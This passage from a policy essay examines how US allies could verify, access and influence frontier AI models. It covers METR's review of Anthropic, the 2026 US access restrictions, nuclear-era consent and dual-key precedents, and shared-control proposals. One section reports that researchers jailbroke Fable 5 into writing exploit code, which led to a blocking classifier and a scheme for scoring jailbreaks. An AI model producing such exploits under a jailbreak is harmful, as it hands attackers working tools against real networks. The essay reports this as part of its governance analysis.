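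The sampling formula gives a rough idea of what whistleblowers can add. Suppose 50 people know about a secret training run and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With five people, it falls to about 10%. These figures are invented, and real colleagues influence one another, but the example shows why a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. It also suggests that whistleblowing could become less effective as AI agents take over more engineering work and fewer people need to know about a project.

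Employees who report to a foreign official may need protection from their own government as well as their employer, because they could be breaking a confidentiality agreement or, in a classified project, the law. Baker and colleagues propose narrowly scoped, non-public reporting. An allied agreement could name a few officials, including at least one American, who may lawfully receive reports about the agreement's specific promises. An engineer could then report a missing safety test without describing how the company trained the model.

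### METR's review of Anthropic

The closest real case of outsiders reviewing confidential records of this kind was in 2026, when Anthropic invited METR to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Most information about AI and its risks has until now come from AI companies themselves, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

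METR's review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training computation, staff numbers, use of AI and test scores, including some scores for unreleased models. Brinsa adds that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

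METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous. The evidence included a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of analysing those scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

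METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but much less sure how much was due to AI and how much to other factors. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest of these other factors. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for it to run.

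METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic also narrowed the review while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and researching safety, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached any conclusion. An ally would want the scope fixed in writing, because otherwise a developer with something to hide could cancel a check before it was finished.

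### The public and private versions of a risk report

METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. The unpublished report was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the unpublished report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

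The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but the public wording put the company safely on one side of a line that its private estimate had nearly reached. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

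METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

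An ally that received only Anthropic's published reports could have raised the complaint about the survey but could not have discovered the discrepancy in August, which an outsider found by reading both versions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, so it evidently chose to let METR publish this criticism.

### What readers of the redacted version could check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

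The reason is plausible. A rival could use an estimate of how much a company's algorithms have improved to judge how much there is to gain, and a list of bottlenecks to decide where to look. Anthropic had made a similar argument about an earlier model, Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's explanation that human research had produced that model's gains. Anthropic called its interviews with the researchers its most direct evidence, and also the evidence it could least support in public. A chemical inspector can ignore the missile under the sheet, but the best evidence of how fast a developer's research is moving is often the information the developer needs to keep secret.

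Readers of the public version could follow the benchmark argument, see how the estimate changed under other assumptions, and judge whether METR had been suitably cautious. They also knew where evidence was missing, because the agreement let METR disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

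They could not check the overall estimate of about two, because METR had based it partly on evidence they could not see. The 80% figure was even harder to check, because it depended on weighing explanations for which some of the evidence was secret. They also could not tell whether each cut was necessary. METR wrote that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Even the unredacted report would not show how Anthropic divided its computing power, because METR never completed that check. A reviewer who works from a company's records and staff, as METR did, would also struggle to notice a model that the company had kept out of those records and hidden from those staff.

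Redactions do not always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what was withheld from the public. An allied reviewer should insist on seeing both versions and on stating whether the redactions matter to its conclusions. Ministers can then judge how far to rely on a report, knowing whether it leaves out nothing important or most of the best evidence.

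A British parliamentary committee has since tried to see the redacted parts of METR's safety report. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reports that its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full text, or the missing material in another form, and for the basis of each redaction. Byrne's letter was dated 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December to provide the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that reasons not to publish the material do not rule out sharing it confidentially.

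Byrne is right to distinguish publishing a training method from showing it to a few people in London. Publication would give the method to every competitor, so it carries a much greater risk. Showing it to the committee would still carry some risk, and the committee would have to show that it could keep the text secure. One compromise would be for a specialist whom both sides accept to read the full report at Anthropic's office, then tell the committee whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether each cut was justified. The committee would still rely on someone else's judgement, but it would have a second opinion from a person METR did not choose. Anthropic could also give the committee a cryptographic fingerprint of the unredacted report now, so that anyone could check that a text released later was the one METR wrote.

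## Who grants access and who can withdraw it

A reviewer's access can rest on a company's goodwill, a voluntary agreement, a statute or a treaty. American developers let AISI and METR examine their models voluntarily, so they can stop doing so. In 2026, however, the main threat to British testing came from the US government, which first ordered and later asked American companies to restrict what they shared. An ally therefore has to protect itself against withdrawal by either the company or the US government.

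### The legal basis of access

AISI has the weakest basis for access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. Its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are voluntary. Giving it that power would require legislation. The British minister Kanishka Narayan told Sandle of Reuters that the government would look at regulation if it came to seem a better way of maintaining this visibility into AI development.

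America's CAISI also works through voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from across the US government can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

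A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships reflect updated memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda usually state intentions that neither side can enforce in court. CAISI's formal position is therefore not much stronger than AISI's, but it is far more secure in practice because the US government can restrict a developer's exports and could be a large customer. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that developers have a commercial incentive to give US security agencies early access, even when it is voluntary.

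RUSI explains that Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act let the EU's AI Office request information and documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and bring in independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses the AI Office is therefore defying the law, but it can legally refuse AISI. RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. They may well show more to an institute that cannot punish them.

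A statute also works best on companies that want to sell in the country that passed it, so it would work poorly for inspecting a model that a developer offers only to American organisations. And a law passed in Brussels or London cannot exempt an American company from American export controls.

Only a treaty would bind the US government itself, and no treaty comparable to the Chemical Weapons Convention covers frontier AI. Under that convention, a challenged state has no right to refuse an inspection, but Congress still gave the president a power to refuse.

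### What is on the record

The US government published its June 2026 order, but most of what is publicly known about the September dispute comes from unnamed officials.

| Date | Event | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order creates a voluntary preview of new models for the US government | Official text |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's statement; an unnamed US official confirmed the letter |
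| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic's statement |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic's statement; a public post by the commerce secretary |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI | Press reports; AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| 24 September | News breaks that the White House asked developers to let US agencies test first | Unnamed US and British officials |
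| 11 October | News breaks that the White House has dropped the request | One newspaper's report |

### The order and the directive

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing and creates no rights enforceable in court.

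The text does not mention allied governments. An institute such as AISI might count as another trusted partner, which would make it second in line for access. But it could not tell when it should get access, because the threshold is secret and only the Americans would know whether a particular model had crossed it.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. AISI and the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

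At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and, on its face, AISI's testers. By several accounts, it was the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips or other hardware (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

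The letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

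Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, including its own older and less capable ones, and all of them could produce the same exploit code. This is the company's own account, and it had an obvious interest in showing that the danger was small. But others can easily check its claim about the other models, because most of them were already publicly available.

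In response to the government's intervention, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The company also promised American agencies expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the agencies' research. It made no equivalent promise to allied governments in the same post.

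The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this on X, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned in stages, starting with a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners. AISI had access to Mythos 5 by late July, when it ran the cyber tests that went wrong.

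The US government could also get a model's release limited without issuing an order. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI planned a limited rollout. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model".

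### The September request and its reversal

By August the US government may have been choosing who could use the most capable models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI needed official approval for their lists of early partners. The White House said participation was voluntary.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. The Financial Times found that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI but had given access to similar American organisations (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). It was the first time AISI had been left out of the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic announced that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model, and that it was coordinating with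 the US government to add others, including international partners. This suggests that the government had a say in who got access, but the announcement does not make clear whether Anthropic held the model back from AISI on its own initiative.

An explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI each declined to comment to one of the two outlets, and the White House did not reply to either outlet.

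The evidence for the reversal is thinner. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, so developers could again give Britain early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, reported that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. Later events fit the Telegraph's account. AISI's study of 23 October included results for Mythos 5.1, and in November the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch.

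Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but 17 days is the time between the two newspaper stories. Mythos 5.1 had been on the market for 40 days when the Telegraph published. Nobody has said publicly when the White House made its request or when AISI first received the model.

### The American reason

A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official added that the developers are American and described the review as standing policy for all new frontier models.

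The security argument has some force. A model that can break into well-defended networks will probably find flaws in American ones, and the government would like to repair those before more people can use the model. But letting a few British testers query a model is much less risky than releasing it to hundreds of companies. British hospitals and power stations also have the same need to prepare, and their defenders lose time to do so when AISI has to wait. In the quoted remarks, the official did not mention AISI's July incident, which would have been a more specific reason for caution.

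The claim of a consistent policy is also hard to reconcile with the testing of Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the Americans and the British tested that model in the same weeks before launch. The Americans may have started first, or the policy may have begun with the June order, but no published document confirms or rules out either explanation.

### How allies responded

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model. After the reversal, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited the Telegraph's report that the British government would push for tougher AI security measures and call for international regulation. Neither step would by itself give AISI a right to test models.

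Others tried to reduce their dependence on American companies. RUSI lists the European Commission's plans for home-grown AI tools and computing infrastructure, and a group of British firms, including BAE Systems, that want to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. RUSI doubts that such projects will bring real independence, but warns that restrictions could drive countries towards openly published Chinese models, which the US government cannot cut off. Withdrawing access could therefore harm US interests, which is probably a better argument for allies to make than an appeal to fairness.

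Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security on 13 October, two days after the reported reversal. The partnership gives Canada information but no right of access to any model. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, the risks they pose and how to test them. The two governments can share sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels. They will also work on common standards, but are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

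A Canadian official might therefore learn from AISI that a new model can break into a hardened network, information that would help anyone defending Canadian banks. AISI's agreements with developers could limit how much detail it passes on, but the announcement does not cover this. Canada would also share Britain's vulnerability, because if Washington kept a model from AISI, AISI would have no results of its own to send to Ottawa. A Canadian tester on secondment to London might eventually query an American model directly, but a repeat of the June directive would shut out both the Canadian and their British colleagues.

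### Rules that might have changed the outcome

RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, what published criteria they use, and what recourse those left out have. Allies could address these questions in an agreement with rules on five points, such as those below.

| Point | What happened in 2026 | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | US agencies were to test first, with no published time limit | US agencies test alone for at most ten days, then allies start automatically |
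| Notice | The June directive took effect at once | 14 days' notice, except in an emergency |
| Grounds | The June letter gave no specific details | Written reasons with the technical evidence, shown to the developer and cleared allied officials |
| Appeal | Allies had no formal route | A joint panel responds within a week, and any restriction lapses after 14 days unless the US renews it |
| Allied nationals | The directive treated all foreigners alike | A standing exemption for named testers at allied institutes |

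An exemption for allied testers would have made the biggest difference to AISI in June. Anthropic could not check every customer's nationality, but it could have kept a short list of accounts open for testers whom both governments had already approved. The US government showed that selective access was possible when it let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 after two weeks. The exemption should cover AISI's named staff regardless of nationality, since a rule for British citizens would exclude a Dutch engineer at the institute.

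Written reasons could have shortened the June suspension for everyone. If Anthropic, CAISI and AISI had received the Amazon report on the first day, each could have checked whether weaker models produced the same code. Anthropic might also have started sooner on the new classifier, which took up part of the delay. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. An agreement could let the United States suspend allied access only when a jailbreak scores above a certain level. Someone other than the developer would have to do the scoring, because a low score would keep the developer's product on sale.

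A notice period would probably have changed little in June, because the government believed it was dealing with a live security flaw and would have invoked the emergency exception. Notice is more useful for a planned change of policy, because it gives an institute time to finish its tests and warn ministers that it will soon lose access to new models.

Limiting how long US agencies can test a model before AISI gets access would have addressed the September dispute most directly. If a developer finishes a model 35 days before launch and US agencies take 30 days, AISI has five, which is about what it got with GPT-6.2 Astra. If the developer finishes 25 days before launch and will not postpone, AISI gets no access until the model is on sale. With a ten-day limit, AISI would have 25 days in the first case and 15 in the second. Testing in parallel would be even better for allies, and Washington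 could protect its own systems by asking them to withhold dangerous findings until it had fixed the flaws. The ten days would have to start on a date that both governments know, because the threshold for covered models is secret.

*Appeal.* An appeal panel would have struggled to resolve the June suspension faster than the politicians and companies, who did so in under three weeks. Automatic expiry might have helped more. Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 on 30 June, and under the rule above the government would have had to either justify excluding them or give them access. With expiry, the government that wants a restriction has to renew it, so an ally doesn't have to challenge a country it depends on.

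The September dispute exposed a gap in all five rules, which do not cover informal requests. The June directive was a legal act with a date and a recipient, but in September the White House apparently just asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold their models back. Nobody can appeal against an informal request, and a developer that complies can describe the decision as its own. A British statute might have helped in September, because the companies could have answered that they were legally obliged to share the models. It would not have helped against the June directive, which they would have had to obey. An agreement between governments should treat any official request to hold a model back as a withdrawal of access, and should leave developers free to tell the ally when they receive one.

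## Allied say over deployment decisions

An ally needs some power over deployment decisions to change them, because secure access to a model does not guarantee any influence over its use. For example, a British institute might find a serious danger, report it to the developer, and then learn from the news that the developer released the model anyway.

### Six powers over a decision

The table lists six such powers from weakest to strongest. The 14-day delay is only an example.

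| Power | What the holder must do | What the ally needs to know | Cost in speed | What the holder reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being told | Announce the decision before it takes effect | The date, the model and the planned users | Almost none | Release plans |
| Being consulted | Hear the ally's view before deciding | The main test results | A few days | Test results, including weak points |
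| Delaying | Wait 14 days if the ally asks | Enough to identify a specific danger | Up to 14 days | Much the same as for consultation |
| Requiring a reasoned reply | Answer an objection in writing before going ahead | The holder's reasoning | As long as a proper answer takes | Some of the evidence behind the decision |
| Consenting | Wait until the ally agrees | The full case for and against | No fixed limit | Potentially anything the ally asks for |
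| Physically preventing | Leave the ally in control of a switch or key | Which model the switch or key controls | None until the ally acts, then a complete stop | How the controls work |

A power to delay deployment differs from a power to withhold consent mainly when the ally does nothing. The holder of the weights can deploy once a delay runs out, but if it needs consent it must wait for an answer, so a slow ministry blocks deployment just as a hostile one would. A consent requirement also puts more pressure on the holder to reveal secrets, because the ally can keep refusing until it is shown more.

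An official can switch off a data centre without knowing anything about the models inside. But to know when that is justified, their government needs about as much information as it would need to give informed consent.

The US government can promise allies only the powers it has itself. Its June 2026 order on frontier AI did not authorise mandatory licensing, so giving allies a right of consent over a private company's model releases would probably require a new law or the company's agreement. A government-led project would avoid this difficulty.

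### Britain's consent to the atomic bomb

Britain once had a right of consent over American use of the atomic bomb. In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work on the bomb. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, committed both countries not to use it against others "without each other's consent". It also barred either country from passing information about the bomb to a third country without the other's agreement.

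The agreement gave Britain a veto over the bomb's use but no general right to learn how to produce it on a large scale. It set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian, who could exchange all information with each other and with their immediate advisers. Scientists working on the same problem could also share their research. But the two countries would exchange information about the design and operation of large plants only under case-by-case arrangements that the committee approved.

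On 4 July 1945, 12 days before the first test explosion, Britain consented to the atomic bomb's use against Japan. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson told the committee of his government's agreement and added that Churchill might want to discuss the matter with President Harry Truman at their coming meeting in Berlin. The committee took note. The published extracts record no discussion of targets, dates or alternatives under that item.

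British ministers may have debated using the bomb, but by July they would have found it very hard to refuse consent. The United States had paid for most of the project, and the American secretary of war expected to use the bomb within weeks. An ally with a right of consent over an AI model would face similar pressure if the model's holder first asked for its agreement the week before launch. The holder would do better to ask earlier as well, for example before a large training run.

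### How the right ended

The consent clause lasted less than four and a half years. Members of Congress, particularly Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, were disturbed by it and pressed the government to end it. In January 1948 the three countries recorded a new arrangement in the minutes of a committee meeting, and the commitment lapsed. Lovett (1948) told Congress's atomic energy committee in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* that the arrangement had removed "all embarrassing political provisions". His legal advisers thought the arrangement did not need Senate approval.

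Britain gave up leverage in the same negotiation. It had stockpiled about 3,200 tons of uranium, which the American weapons programme needed. British negotiators arrived with instructions not to ship any of it, but they agreed to reduce the stockpile to a small fraction of its size. The United States also got the Belgian Congo's entire uranium output for two years.

In return, Britain got less technical cooperation than it had hoped. A 1945 memorandum had promised "full and effective cooperation", but Truman later insisted that this covered only basic science, not the construction of plants. Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, recalls that after 1948 the two countries exchanged information in nine agreed areas. The United States still shared less than Britain wanted, mainly because of a 1946 American law. An allied AI agreement could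 fail in the same way if a president signed it privately and Congress later objected. Congressional approval at the start would make the agreement harder to reach but also harder to abandon.

### Consultation without a veto

Britain tried to recover some influence in December 1950, after Truman's remarks at a press conference raised fears that he might use the bomb in China. Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*, records that Truman told Prime Minister Clement Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, and Truman refused.

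The promise was weakened within a day, when the joint statement of 8 December expressed only Truman's desire to keep Attlee "at all times informed" of developments that might lead to the bomb's use (Truman Library, 1950). American officials then asked the British to remove the original promise from their minutes. The British kept it in their own files but deleted it from the copy they gave to the Americans. An AI agreement should therefore define consultation, for instance as a meeting at least ten days before a decision, with the test results available beforehand.

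NATO later made nuclear consultation a regular practice. Its Nuclear Planning Group, founded in December 1966, first met in April 1967 with seven defence ministers. Four countries had permanent seats, and others took turns in the remaining three until rotation ended in 1979. Every NATO member except France now belongs. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, the group discusses policy, planning, exercises and the safety of the weapons, and decides by consensus. The United States chairs the group's senior advisory body.

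The group decides by consensus, which gives members such as Belgium and Canada real influence over shared policy but no veto over an American president's order. According to a 1950 US position paper, only the president could legally authorise the bomb's use. Members can still shape the plans a president would choose from in a crisis, and they do not need warhead designs to do so.

A similar group for AI could agree on rules before anyone knew which model they would affect. For example, it might decide that any model able to break into a hardened network should go first to defenders in every member country. The holder could still override the rule, but its allies would know it had done so. This arrangement is probably the strongest form of consultation the United States would accept today, since the group would discuss policies and test results but leave decisions about individual releases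 to the holder.

### Shared control of missiles in Britain

Britain had more say when the weapons were on its own territory. In the State Department's *Communiqué Issued by President Truman and Prime Minister Churchill* (1952), the two leaders reaffirmed that using American bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision". The United States needed Britain's cooperation to launch an attack from those bases, although Britain could not stop one launched from American soil.

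In February 1958 the two governments applied the same principle to Thor, an American nuclear missile. Under the UK government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), Britain would provide the sites, own the missiles and operate them with its own crews, while the United States would keep ownership, custody and control of the warheads. Both governments had to agree to a launch. Under this *dual-key* arrangement, Britain could prevent a launch by withholding its crews, and the United States by withholding the warheads. British crews needed to know how to operate the missile, but not how the warhead worked.

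Some members of Parliament doubted that this amounted to much control. Hansard (1958) records George Brown's complaint that Britain would have less control over Thor than over its own bombers. Another member, Frank Beswick, suggested that only the Americans could decide how the missiles were used. The defence minister, Duncan Sandys, replied that a launch would need a positive decision by both governments, not just their military commanders. He would not describe how the two governments would consult.

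Britain could not fire the Thor missiles on its own, as critics said, but it could prevent their use, which is the power an ally would want over a dangerous AI model. Dual control also has a safer default than an off switch, because a Thor missile stayed on the ground unless both governments acted, whereas a data centre keeps running unless somebody switches it off.

Joint control applied only to particular weapons in particular places. The AI equivalent would be a data centre in Norway that ran a model only with Norwegian approval. If the holder had another copy in Texas, Norway could stop the model from running in Norway, but the holder could still run it in Texas.

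### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought proposes giving allies both votes and physical controls. Its "Intelsat for AGI" would develop artificial general intelligence, which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. One or more companies would do the technical work under contract. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, giving it a near-monopoly.

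The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) plus Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are important to the chip supply chain. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries that follow its rules, whether or not they join, and sell the remaining 23% to other governments and to companies.

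Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require at least six of the nine founders.

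The United States accepted limits of this kind under the original rules of Intelsat, the satellite organisation. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began with 60.1% of Intelsat's votes in 1964. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so European countries acting alone could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

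In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The United States had also agreed to renegotiate the arrangement later, and from 1973 its share of the vote could not exceed 40%. But satellites were less important to American military power than advanced AI is likely to be, so Washington might not be as generous again.

### Which decisions allies could block

With nine founders, any four can block a major decision because the other five are too few to pass it. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do so together, and so could the four chip countries. The United States could break either block by winning over one member.

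| Decision | Could four allied founders block it? | Could the United States block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a new model | Yes | Yes |
| Publishing a model's weights | Yes | Yes |
| Changing the basic rules for a model's behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing which company develops the models | Yes | Yes |
| Starting a larger training run | No, unless an agreed safety policy forbids it | Yes |
| Withdrawing a model already in use | Yes, if it counts as a major decision | Yes |
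| Decrypting the weights | Yes | No, if six other founders agree |

Allies could therefore stop a release but could not vote to withdraw a model over American objections. If a model that seemed safe at launch turned out to be dangerous three months later, they would have to persuade the United States or use their switches.

The two-thirds vote might give allies less protection than it seems. If all shares count towards the total, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points of support from others. But companies cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23% and the total excluded their shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could reach two-thirds alone. If only the founders voted, it would have 77.6%.

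The agreement of six founders would then be the only check on the United States. Forethought includes this requirement in its main proposal but omits it from the draft treaty in the appendix. A government that signed the draft as written could have no power to block anything. Allies should insist on the six-founder requirement, which does not depend on who buys the shares.

### Holding a part of the key

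Each founder's part of the encrypted weights would be useless alone. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the proposal, suggests doing this with Shamir's Secret Sharing. The simplest way would be to encrypt the weights with a secret key and divide the key among the founders.

Suppose the key is the number 5, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. The project draws a straight line that starts at 5 and rises by 3 at each step. It tells Britain the height after one step (8), Japan the height after two (11) and Canada the height after three (14). Britain and Japan can together work out that the line rises by 3 per step, so it must have started at 8 − 3 = 5. Britain alone can't work out the key, because a line that reaches 8 after one step could have started anywhere. Real systems use remainders, as in clock arithmetic, so that one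 country's number gives no clue to the key.

To require parts from six of nine founders, the project would use a more complicated curve that six points determine but five do not. Any four founders could then keep the weights locked by withholding their parts, although they could not read the weights.

This version would also let six allies unlock the weights without the United States if they had a copy of the encrypted file, which is incompatible with keeping the weights in American hands. One solution is to split the key into two numbers that add up to it. If the key were 500, the United States might hold 180, and each of the eight allies would hold a share of the other number, 320, so that any five could combine their shares to recover it. Unlocking the model would then require the United States and at least five allies.

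The key parts control only the initial unlocking of a model. The model has to be decrypted while it runs, so a holder with full control of the machines could keep the decrypted copy and never need the key parts again. The arrangement would therefore also need secure hardware or some way to stop the machines.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes chips that would begin a training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. If the chips also needed weekly approval from every party, allies could stop a model by not renewing theirs. Such features would still take time to develop and build into new generations of chips.

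### Belfield's allied partnership

In the same work, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western companies that would require less of the US. It resembles the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that paid more received more technology and earlier access. The partners would start with one pilot model and increase their investment if it went well.

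Belfield expects that the US government would make the decisions after notifying and consulting its allies, because equal votes could lead to gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. Allies would have what Belfield calls "voice" and "exit". They could negotiate terms before joining, raise concerns later, and withdraw if dissatisfied. Belfield argues that such a project could not easily start a secret training run, because the partners would have to share information about the run's timing, size and data.

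The partnership offers allies only the two lowest powers in the table. The main computing clusters would be in the United States, under American security, so a country that withdrew would leave behind the machines it had helped to pay for. Withdrawing would hurt the project most before construction, when the country's money was still uncommitted, or if the country also stopped supplying something the project needed. Washington seems more likely to accept Belfield's plan than Forethought's, but Belfield's would protect allies much less in a serious disagreement.

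### Speed in a race or a crisis

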